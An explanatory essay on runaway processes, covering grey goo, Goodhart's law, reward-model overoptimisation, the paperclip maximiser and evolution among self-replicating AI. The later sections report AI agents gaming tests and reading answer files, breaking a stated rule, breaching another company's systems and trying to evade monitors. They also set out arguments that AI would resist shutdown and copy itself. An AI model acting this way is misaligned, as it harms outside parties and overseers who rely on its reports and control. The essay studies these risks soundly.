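Freitas's central physical point still holds despite these objections. Copying produces heat, so wasteful replicators cannot convert the biosphere in hours, and a fast outbreak that feeds on living matter would be easy to notice. His work also showed that the growth formula alone predicts very poorly how quickly a replicator could cover the planet. But his estimate of 20 months depends on wasteful machines and on an overestimate of the heat, and even a long warning would help only people who already had a defence.

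### Whether anyone could build the machines

All these calculations assume that a machine could build copies of itself from molecules. Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of the carbon molecules called fullerenes, denied that this was possible. His exchange of letters with Drexler appeared in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003).

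Smalley had argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine controlling a chemical reaction atom by atom would need many tiny fingers. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit around the reaction, because they are made of atoms themselves, and too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and stay attached. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position, and the atoms would then rearrange as they do in any reaction. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers.

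Smalley responded to the comparison with enzymes. He argued that known enzymes work in water and cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. An assembler that worked in water would have many of the limitations of living things, while one that did not would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

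Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices in a nanofactory would take the place of water and random motion, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until the right moment. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together.

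Smalley's objection to fingers was sound, but it did not apply to Drexler's proposal. They disagreed mainly about how many reactions a machine could carry out reliably by position alone. Smalley expected very few but did not prove that the number had to be so small, and Drexler had calculations but no working machine. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal, although researchers can now fold DNA into planned shapes, move individual atoms and design proteins with AI.

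The dispute has limited bearing on grey goo. Bacteria already forage and replicate in water, so a replicator needs no new chemistry to do so. If Smalley was right, an artificial replicator would have to be much more like a bacterium than like Drexler's tough machines, and other organisms might be able to eat it. If Drexler was right, engineers could build tougher machines, but the nanofactories he was defending by 2003 contained "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots".

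Smalley also thought that talk of such dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler replied that false assurances that the dangers were impossible would not calm people and might eventually provoke a backlash against the scientists who gave them.

### The later standing of grey goo

In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported on nanotechnology for the British government. They found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and urged regulators to focus on more immediate questions, such as whether nanoparticles are toxic. The following month, Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* called visions of grey goo "probably wide of the mark", but argued that more ambitious forms of nanotechnology were still worth pursuing.

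By then Drexler regretted the term. He and Phoenix had just published their case for factories without free-living replicators, and in a June 2004 article he called grey goo an "obsolete distraction". He had described a worst case in 1986 because he feared that readers excited by the benefits of nanotechnology would ignore its dangers. Instead, people came to associate the field mainly with swarming nanobugs, and researchers who wanted to distance themselves from that image began to deny that molecular manufacturing was possible. Drexler still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave out the risks, and he did not claim that physical law forbids runaway replication.

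Phoenix and Mike Treder, both of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, reassessed the danger in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They considered Drexler's original fear of an accident obsolete because it assumed a manufacturing method that nobody still proposed. They thought a deliberate release was still possible, but that a replicator would be clumsier and less effective than a non-replicating weapon for most military purposes. They still took the consequences seriously, because a small enough replicator would be hard to clean up completely and, if nothing could digest it, might persist even if it were not very efficient.

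Phoenix and Treder gave more weight to what people might make in nanofactories. They thought it plausible that a briefcase full of tiny weapons could kill a large share of the people in a stadium. Their conference abstract, *Small Machines, Big Choices*, lists a fast-moving arms race leading to global war as the first danger, then economic disruption and worldwide oppressive government, but does not include grey goo.

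Replication still matters to these risks because the factories could multiply. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2014), Phoenix noted that a factory able to copy itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month if it had enough feedstock. People would have to order and supply each new factory, but a government in an arms race might gladly keep doing so.

More recent assessments mostly agree. Snodin (2021), in *Nanotechnology*, concluded that the products of current research do not pose a global catastrophic risk, but that mature nanotechnology could enable extremely powerful surveillance and highly destructive weapons. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) considers the chance of accidentally designing a replicator that can live on the elements in the biosphere vanishingly small. It therefore treats grey goo as a risk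 from malicious use, and judges even that improbable because factories could be designed not to build self-replicating machines.

The argument against accidental grey goo is strong, because a machine would need several difficult abilities that no factory requires, but the argument against deliberate grey goo is weaker. Factories that check their customers' orders would stop many attackers, but a government could build its own factory without the check. Phoenix and Treder had a better reason to expect little interest in grey goo as a weapon, which was that attackers would have easier and more controllable ones. This would not deter someone who wanted indiscriminate destruction, so *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015), a study of how astronomers might detect dead civilisations on other planets, keeps weaponised grey goo on its list of possible causes of their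 destruction. It suggests looking for an unusual amount of dust with grains all of the same size.

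## Goodhart's law and runaway optimisation

Grey goo would be dangerous because it multiplied, whatever its makers had built it to do. A system that never copies itself can also do harm if it keeps raising a number that no longer reflects what people want. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, recall a famous and perhaps apocryphal Soviet cartoon of the 1950s in which a nail factory meets its annual quota, set in tons, by making one enormous nail.

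Here the target, or what people want, is usable nails, and the proxy is their weight. Optimisation pressure is the strength of the push to raise the proxy. An employer who hires the applicant with the highest test score applies much more pressure when choosing from ten thousand applicants than from ten.

### Goodhart's remark

The economist Charles Goodhart ran into the problem at the Bank of England, which he joined in 1968. The Bank asked him to find out how predictable the demand for money was. By 1970 he had an equation that linked the amount of money in the economy to incomes and interest rates, and it fitted past data well. The Bank used it as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, because if the equation held, interest rates alone could control the amount of money.

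The Bank announced the reform in 1971. Over the next two years lending and deposits grew far faster than the equation implied. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, put much of the blame on the reform. Banks, now free to compete, offered much higher interest on large deposits, until some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it. A narrower measure of money, to which the Bank gave less weight, continued to behave as expected. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and Goodhart noticed that the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch.

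He turned this into a joking footnote in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published the following year. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, suggests that Goodhart may have exaggerated for effect. The footnote does seem too strong even for his own case, because growth in the broad measure of money rose and fell ahead of inflation in those years, so it still carried some information after his equation had failed.

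The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By "target", the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern meant a proxy adopted as a goal. She used the sentence in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, following an earlier paper by Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students as more of them are expected to get one.

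Neither version of Goodhart's law claims that pursuing the measure does harm. A thermometer with a candle held under it stops measuring the temperature of the room, but the room is no colder. Showing that there is a hazard also requires knowing how the proxy fails.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law. The regressional variant occurs because almost every proxy contains some error, and anyone who selects for a high score also selects for error that raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of machines that reason about a world they are part of, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably play better than average, but few of them will be the best players available.

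In the extremal variant, optimising the proxy leads to conditions where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind speed, which varies with height differently near the ground than above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. An engineer who derived the rule from short masts and used it to choose the height of a very tall one could be badly wrong, even if every measurement was accurate.

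The causal variant occurs when someone acts on the proxy and the action does not affect the target. Steele imagines a government noticing that births follow wedding ring sales by about a year, so it restricts the sale of rings to slow population growth. Couples then marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and ring sales no longer predict births.

The adversarial variant requires someone else with different goals. According to a story that may be legend, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Hood and Piotrowska cite a better-documented case, in which hospitals blurred the line between admitting emergency patients and starting their treatment, so that waiting times looked shorter.

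Goodhart's own case fits the causal variant best, because the Bank's reform changed how banks behaved, which broke the relationship the reform relied on. The variants often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant do not claim that their categories match what Goodhart originally discussed.

The variants differ greatly in how much trouble they cause. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant as unavoidable, but *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows how large the errors are can discount the scores. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because the system's behaviour can change sharply as optimisation pressure increases.

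### What a very high score is worth

A short calculation shows why the regressional variant is fairly harmless. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both value and error are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Because value and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of any given score on average. An option that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2.

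Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both averages are zero, it becomes

expected value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If the error has three times the variance of the value, the expected value is a quarter of the score, so a score of 4 predicts a value of 1. This fraction is always positive, so a higher score always predicts a higher value. Picking the top scorer is therefore still the best choice, even though its value will on average be lower than its score.

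This reassuring result depends on errors following a bell curve, in which very large errors hardly ever occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme cases are much more common. Wealth is heavy-tailed because some people are many thousands of times richer than average, while height is light-tailed because nobody is even ten times as tall as average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score can stop indicating a high value. This happens if the errors are independent of the values and extreme values are sufficiently rare compared with extreme errors. If someone accepts only options that score above a threshold and keeps raising it, the average value of the accepted options eventually falls back to the average of all options, because nearly every option that passes has a huge error and an ordinary value.

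If the values still follow a bell curve but large errors become only eight times rarer each time their size doubles, the expected value at very high scores is roughly 4 divided by the score. It is about 0.4 at a score of 10, compared with 5 when the errors also followed a bell curve, and about 0.04 at a score of 100. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this a strong Goodhart's law, because among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower expected value.

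Despite the word "catastrophic" in the title, the value in this theorem falls only to the average, so selection does no better or worse than choosing at random. Optimisation does actual harm only if the proxy rises at the target's expense. That can happen when both draw on the same limited resources, as when a school takes hours away from science to drill pupils for a reading test.

### A reward that rises and then falls

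Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured positive harm of this kind in 2022, on language models that are now several generations old. Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This score is a proxy for what people would think of the answers.

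Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead and called its score the "gold" reward. They used this model to label which answer was better in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, which the optimisation never used.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the model itself. With both methods, the gold reward at first rose along with the proxy score, then peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

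Let d measure how far the optimised model's behaviour has moved from the original. (It is the square root of a standard statistical measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) If the original model's gold reward is set to zero, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how strongly the gain reverses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. Once either curve falls below zero, the optimised model is worse than the original.

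Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced overoptimisation. Surprisingly, a larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one.

They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. If extrapolated, both formulas predict a loss that grows without limit, but nobody has tested them that far. The gold reward was also a model's score, so the experiment leaves out any gap between people's recorded judgements and what they really want.

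*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found earlier for reinforcement learning also fits newer training methods that have no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the range in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward.

Engineers often try to prevent this by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues show that it can fail completely if the reward has heavy-tailed errors. Suppose one answer in 100,000 earns a million extra points by exploiting an error. The average reward rises by ten points, but the model incurs almost no penalty because it behaves as before almost all the time. The two reward models they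 examined appeared to be light-tailed, so this problem probably doesn't explain past failures, though it could arise with future rewards.

### Models gaming their tests

Language models now work as agents, so they can raise a score by acting on the system that scores them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that the evaluation organisation METR documented this in production systems in 2025. It also describes experiments in simple text-based worlds, where the agent sees one reward and the researchers keep a hidden safety score. Leading models earned high visible rewards but failed on the hidden score, without any training on the task. When the researchers trained smaller models in these worlds, the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they came across the safe one, and further training did not correct them.

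The broadest measurements come from *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine agents on ten kinds of task. Most of the tasks make clear that the user expects honest work, but contain a clue to a way of cheating. In one, the agent has to work out from visual evidence where someone took a photograph, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. An agent that notices this clue is counted as cheating only if it tries to read the file.

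The cheating score, averaged over the ten categories, ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. Earlier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, cheated less on matched tasks, even when they found an opportunity. Telling the agents to do their own work or not to cheat often reduced cheating a lot but did not reliably prevent it. In a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next command.

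These percentages measure how often agents took opportunities that researchers had planted, so they don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score does not prove that an agent is honest. Even so, the results agree with those of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested five models on text-based games. In most settings, the models cheated more as the games became harder. When models could remember earlier games, those that had started to cheat tended to cheat again.

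Similar behaviour has appeared outside such tests. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic undid part of a training run after its agents learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn an honesty reward, and to address reviewers who were not mentioned in their instructions. In a more serious 2026 case, OpenAI agents under evaluation with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

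### When to call it runaway

Most of these cases are examples of Goodhart's law but not of runaway optimisation, in which further gains on the proxy do harm and nothing inside the system stops the optimisation. Someone who picks basketball players by height gets a weaker team than they might have had, but the team doesn't get worse with each extra inch. An agent that opens an answer key can get full marks, and it then has nothing to gain from more cheating.

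Gao and colleagues' experiment is a small example of runaway optimisation. Once the gold reward had peaked, each further step made the answers worse. The optimisation used only the proxy, so it could not detect the decline and would have continued for as long as the researchers kept it running. The damage was limited to bad text, and they could end it by stopping the program.

Anthropic's training run was similar, since nothing in the reward would have discouraged the disclaimers and people had to step in. The break-in at Hugging Face went further in one respect, because the pursuit of a score harmed a company outside the evaluation. For such harm to grow without limit, the system would also have to keep raising its proxy score, keep finding the resources to do so, and keep anyone from stopping it.

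### The paperclip maximiser

In 2003, Nick Bostrom described a system of this kind, a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, then increasing amounts of space, into facilities for making paperclips. It uses the materials and energy that people depend on, though it has no hostility toward them. It might copy or improve itself to make more paperclips, but the basic argument does not depend on either.

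More paperclips benefit the factory's owners only up to a point. The machine keeps increasing the number far beyond that point, so the scenario is an extreme case of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. It rests on three premises.

1. The goal is unbounded, so one more paperclip is always worth making, and the machine values nothing else that would make it stop.
2. The machine has enough ability to obtain the resources it needs despite human opposition.
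3. Nobody corrects the goal or stops the machine in time.

Bostrom also assumes that a machine can be intelligent without having good goals. It might understand that its makers never wanted so many paperclips, yet have no reason to care. In the protein task, Claude Opus 5 stated the rule correctly and then broke it, which makes this assumption easier to accept.

The first premise is the least secure as a description of current AI. Many training rewards have a maximum, such as passing every test of a piece of software, and a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure that Kwa and colleagues describe. Current agents also do not behave as if they had one overriding goal. Phan and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work episode but in only 2 per cent of its board games. In a chess task, rewriting one sentence of the prompt sharply reduced cheating. A machine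 that pursued only its score should be less affected by such a change, although an agent may sometimes behave well only because it has not found an opportunity to cheat.

A powerful machine may not stop even if its goal is limited. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. This argument holds only if the machine gives no weight to saving resources. A machine designed to stop at 99 per cent confidence, or to take into account the resources each further check would use, would not have this reason to continue, but designers would still have to build in that restraint successfully.

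The second premise has gained the most support since 2003. Phan and colleagues note that systems trained by reinforcement learning have solved long-standing mathematical problems, including the existence and smoothness of solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They add that agents have carried out operations against computer systems that would be felonies if a person did them. Taking over the world's industry against organised resistance would require far more, and no system has shown that it can do this.

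The danger of a capable machine with an unbounded goal comes from what the goal leaves out. If the goal included everything people care about, the machine might do limited harm. Gao and colleagues cite a mathematical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a proxy omits some features that people value. Under certain conditions, optimising that proxy leads to an unbounded loss, whatever the optimisation method. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) considers the strongest form of this claim, which it calls the "Extinction-level" Goodhart's law: almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it far enough. The paper focuses on what a model would have to contain to be used to evaluate the claim. According to the paper, earlier models did not address that question, so the mathematics does not yet show that a real machine would behave like Bostrom's.

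The main objection to the scenario is that real systems level off or people correct them. A factory runs out of steel or customers, and a test has a maximum mark. When something goes wrong, people usually notice and change the measure or the rules. Late in 1973, for example, the Bank of England introduced the "corset", a scheme that restrained the growth of interest-bearing deposits, and the excessive growth in Goodhart's broad measure of money quickly subsided. Anthropic likewise undid its training run after it found the problem.

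Levelling off may come too late to help, as with the computer worms. A machine that could mine its own iron would also not stop when its suppliers ran out of steel. Correction is a better safeguard, but people may be slow to see the need for it because the number they are watching keeps improving. The system may also adapt to correction. When the Bank brought back the corset in 1976, the banks were better prepared to get round it. Phan and colleagues report that AI agents have already tried to evade systems that monitor them.

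Gao and colleagues' formula roughly indicates how much correction would be needed. Suppose engineers divide the optimisation into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh human judgements before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, the gold reward peaks k times as far out and k times as high. There is still a peak, so engineers who want to optimise twice as far before the gold reward starts to fall have to collect fresh judgements twice as many times. Gao and colleagues expect this rule to break down when the rounds become very short. The rule also assumes that the model is not deliberately manipulating the reward model, and they warned that more capable systems might one day do so.

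## How replication and optimisation combine

People use "runaway" for three feedback loops. In replication, the number of copies grows because each copy makes more. In runaway optimisation, the pressure on a proxy grows because training or tuning reinforces whatever raised the score last time. In self-improvement, a system's ability grows because a more able system is better at improving itself.

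Replicators stop spreading when they run short of materials or room, or when defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear. An optimiser stops when its score reaches a maximum or when somebody replaces the measure it is scored on. Removing copies does not help against an optimiser, because a single system is enough to do the harm.

Self-improvement is the least familiar of the three. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic had not built such a system, but by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's software. In one recurring test, Claude rewrites the program that trains a small AI model so that the training runs faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos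 Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. People had set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and Anthropic found that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals.

Suppose each improvement makes possible another that is r times as large. If r is below 1, the gains shrink and their total never exceeds 1/(1 − r) times the first one, just as an outbreak with an R below 1 dies out. If r is above 1, the gains grow until something else limits them. Anthropic mentions chips, electricity, research judgement and the speed at which people can review what the AI writes as possible limits. If people keep 5 per cent of the work and do it no faster than before, development can speed up at most 20-fold, however quickly the AI does the rest. A company could remove this limit by dropping human review, but it would lose a chance to catch mistakes.

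### Matching the remedy to the hazard

The table sorts four examples by whether they replicate and whether they pursue a goal. A system counts as pursuing a goal if it, or the process that tunes it, chooses actions by how they affect a score. The feed in the table is the stream of posts a social media app picks for each user.

| Example | Replicates? | Pursues a goal? | How it goes wrong | What helps |
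|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical spill | No | No | The contents of the tank escape | Smaller stocks, containment, cleaning up |
| Grey goo | Yes | No | Survivors of a clean-up multiply again | Removing copies faster than they appear, or withholding an input |
| Feed tuned for clicks | No | Yes | Clicks keep rising while users are worse off | A better measure, or less tuning |
| Paperclip maximiser | Perhaps | Yes | It takes resources that people need | A safer goal, and control over every copy |

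A remedy for one kind of hazard can be useless against another. Quarantine doesn't help with the social media feed, because the feed already runs where its owners want it to. They could instead replace the score it optimises, for example by asking users a week later whether the posts were worth reading. That remedy wouldn't work on grey goo, which doesn't optimise a score.

The paperclip maximiser shows why engineers might need both kinds of remedy. If they only prevented it from copying itself, a single machine could still get ordinary factories to make paperclips. Correcting that machine's goal might not be enough either, because they might overlook an earlier copy that still had the old goal.

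### Copying as a means

An optimiser might start to replicate because copies would help it reach its goal. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) gave the best-known argument that advanced AI systems would seek survival and resources. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. He extended the argument to copying in talks and later writing.

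1. An intelligent system chooses the actions it expects to serve its goal best.
2. A system that someone has switched off can do nothing for its goal, so staying on serves almost any goal.
3. More money, materials and computing power also serve almost any goal.
4. Copies in different places protect the goal against the loss of any one of them, and may achieve more together than one system could alone.
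5. A capable system will therefore tend to resist shutdown, gather resources and copy itself, even if its goal mentions none of these.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. He predicted that the robot would break into other machines and copy itself unless people designed it very carefully.

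The fourth step covers two motives for copying, insurance and labour, and they lead to very different numbers of copies. Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, and one survivor is enough to reach the goal. One copy succeeds 90 per cent of the time, two succeed 99 per cent of the time and three 99.9 per cent. The second copy adds nine percentage points, but the third adds only 0.9. If the agent thinks another copy is worth making only when it adds at least one percentage point, it will stop at two. Copying for labour has no such limit, because if every paperclip machine makes a thousand paperclips a day, the thousandth machine contributes as much as the second.

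The value of copies also depends on how the goal is worded, as Omohundro (2013) accepted in *Rational agents have universal drives*. A robot whose goal is to win games itself gains nothing when a copy wins, but a robot whose goal is for robots of its kind to win gains a great deal.

An agent might also distrust its copies. Omohundro expected each copy to go on protecting itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Distrust may therefore lead an agent to make fewer copies, but it also gives each copy a reason to resist shutdown even when the others are safe. An exact copy of the agent's weights starts with the same goal, so the agent has more reason to worry about later changes, such as retraining.

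Cost is a stronger objection for now. Copying a model's weights costs little, but running a large model takes expensive computers, and Hintze thinks people would easily notice if a current model spread covertly. An agent with an hour-long task might also finish it before a copy could help.

Critics object to the argument's first step, which assumes that the system considers the whole world when choosing an action. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) points out that a chess program searches only through moves on a board, so its goal has no meaning beyond them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, adds that chess computers now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control than before. Both are right about chess programs, but an agent that runs commands on a computer can take many more actions, including copying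 a file.

*AI prediction case study 5* distinguishes a weak claim, that an AI could end up with these drives, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. It finds that Omohundro's paper strongly supports the weak claim. The strong claim depends on how developers train their systems and on whether those systems choose actions the way the argument assumes. Only experiments can show how often real models try to copy themselves.

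### Selection without a goal

Replicators that pursue no goal can still become better at copying themselves through natural selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes three conditions for this from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Inheritance: they pass their characteristics on to later generations.
- Unequal copying: some variants multiply faster than others.

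A small difference in replication speed soon produces a large difference in numbers. Suppose one variant doubles every 10 hours and another every 9. In 30 days, or 720 hours, the slower one doubles 72 times and the faster one 80 times. If they started in equal numbers, the faster one is then 2^8 = 256 times as common and makes up 99.6 per cent of the population. The ratio of faster to slower doubles every 90 hours, so even if the faster variant had started as one in a million, it would have matched the slower one in number after about 75 days.

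Few populations could double 72 times before they ran out of resources, but the ratio between the variants does not depend on the population growing overall. If both variants have the same death rate and the total population stays constant, the faster-replicating one still gains on the slower one just as quickly.

A formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher shows how variation drives the process. A variant's fitness is the number of copies it leaves. As Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets it out, if every copy is exact, average fitness rises in each generation by

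variance of fitness / average fitness

For example, if half the population leaves one copy each and the other half leaves three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. The formula gives a rise of 0.5, to 2.5. This is correct, because three-quarters of the next generation leave three copies each and the rest leave one.

Selection therefore optimises for copying, whatever the designer wanted. If some self-replicating cleaning robots skip the cleaning to build more robots, and their offspring do the same, they will eventually outnumber the rest. The designer's purpose lasts only as long as serving it helps a robot copy itself, or at least does not hinder its copying.

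Selection among replicators resembles Goodhart's law, except that in the wild nobody chooses the number of copies as a proxy for anything, and the most common variant really has left the most copies. There is no better measure to switch to, so people have to change the surroundings or remove the replicators. Selection also acts only on present success, so it can favour a variant that copies fast today even if that variant will use up what its descendants need.

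The comparison with runaway optimisation works much better when people decide which replicators reproduce. In one of Hintze's experiments with small language models, a program picked the parents of each generation by how little computing they used to replicate, which served as a proxy for successful replication. A mutant with broken genes used very little because it hardly trained its model. It took 99 of the 100 places as a parent in generation 17, and the population died out in generation 18 because the mutant's offspring could not replicate.

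### Language models that evolve

Hintze's original self-replicating text was nearly all program code, so every error in the code was fatal and left no working variants for selection to act on. He therefore built a deliberately poor replicator whose settings came from 48 short lines, or genes. An error in a gene usually changed a setting slightly without breaking the program. At first only about 5.5 per cent of the offspring were exact copies.

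A hundred of these models then competed. Each received the same amount of computing, which it used first to train and then to produce offspring. Models that needed less computing to train could produce more offspring, and those that copied themselves accurately had more offspring that worked. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of offspring were exact copies. The improvement came from two mutations that spread through the whole population. One made the model wider and the other raised its learning rate.

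More accurate copying produces less new variation for selection to act on, and perfect copying produces none. DNA copying is nearly perfect. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, cites a rate in complex cells of at most about one mutation per ten billion base pairs in each generation. But genomes are long and populations are large, so new variants keep appearing. A computer can copy a file of weights with no errors. Selection can still act on existing differences, so if exact copies of two different models compete, the faster may displace the slower. After that, the variance in fitness is zero and, by Fisher's formula, fitness stops rising. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about most computer viruses, which reproduce at different rates but do not mutate.

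Agents that copy their weights exactly could still evolve if something else varies between copies. An agent could pass on identical weights with slightly different instructions, and copies whose instructions helped them spread would become more common.

Hintze also tried making the weights themselves mutate, and this worked badly. Each model wrote a program that copied its weights with small random changes. The model's success depended on a simple game in which the program's controller had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes built up faster than selection could remove them. Twelve others at that rate stopped evolving because mutations had turned the line that altered the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores, so all later copies were exact. The populations that kept evolving improved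 only from 50 per cent to an average of between 57 and 60 per cent on the game.

Another set-up, in which the replicator's training program deliberately varied only the controller, reached perfect play in 107 steps. But Hintze's software used game scores to choose which offspring continued, so the process was closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild.

Parts that were not under selection decayed. One lineage of models started with 100 facts, such as the capital of France, that made no difference to its survival. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing the facts had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the questions about them correctly. This is direct evidence that a lineage can lose what its designer put in even when nothing selects against it.

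Hintze tested whether a realistic language model could train a child model from scratch on text that the parent wrote. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). After two or three days of training on one powerful processor, the child could reproduce the self-copying program almost exactly, but had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests. Training a population of 100 better-trained children on one high-end consumer graphics card would take about four and a half years.

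Writing the program was easier. When asked, five of nine flagship models and two open-weight models wrote a working self-replicating text. The smaller open-weight model had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model in the teaching test. Models small enough to evolve with little computing power were therefore too small to write their own replicator. Hintze worries more about tiny models, which can already evolve this way and which someone might select for exploiting a security weakness instead of catching blocks.

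### Why machines evolve less readily

Drexler had argued on more general grounds that machines evolve less readily than organisms. According to Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, he held that a system can evolve only if it often survives small, uncoordinated changes to its structure. A slightly longer leg bone still works because muscles, skin and blood vessels grow to fit it, but a slightly larger gear jams unless someone also changes the gears next to it.

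Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* replies that variation occurs in the genome, so the finished body can be as rigid as any machine, as long as small changes to the genome still produce workable designs. Hintze's experiments support both sides. The text made almost entirely of code behaved as Drexler predicted, because nearly any change broke it. An equally conventional computer program did evolve once its settings came from genes that tolerated errors.

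Designers can use this brittleness as a safeguard. Freitas and Merkle recommend designs in which small changes reliably stop the machine from working, which would make it hard for the machines to evolve. The safeguard is weaker against an AI that redesigns its own successors, because it could change many parts at once and make them fit together.

### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks that natural selection will act on AI systems even if none of them escape. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They vary, developers build new ones from old ones, and those that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace others. He expects competition to favour "selfish" traits, which increase the influence of AI systems at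 people's expense, whether or not the systems have selfish motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts an AI as selfish if it helps people to build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Farmers can select cattle for docility. AI companies likewise choose which models to develop further, and their customers mostly want obedient ones. Companies also borrow ideas from competitors and redesign systems wholesale, so the process has little in common with the slow build-up of blind mutations. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

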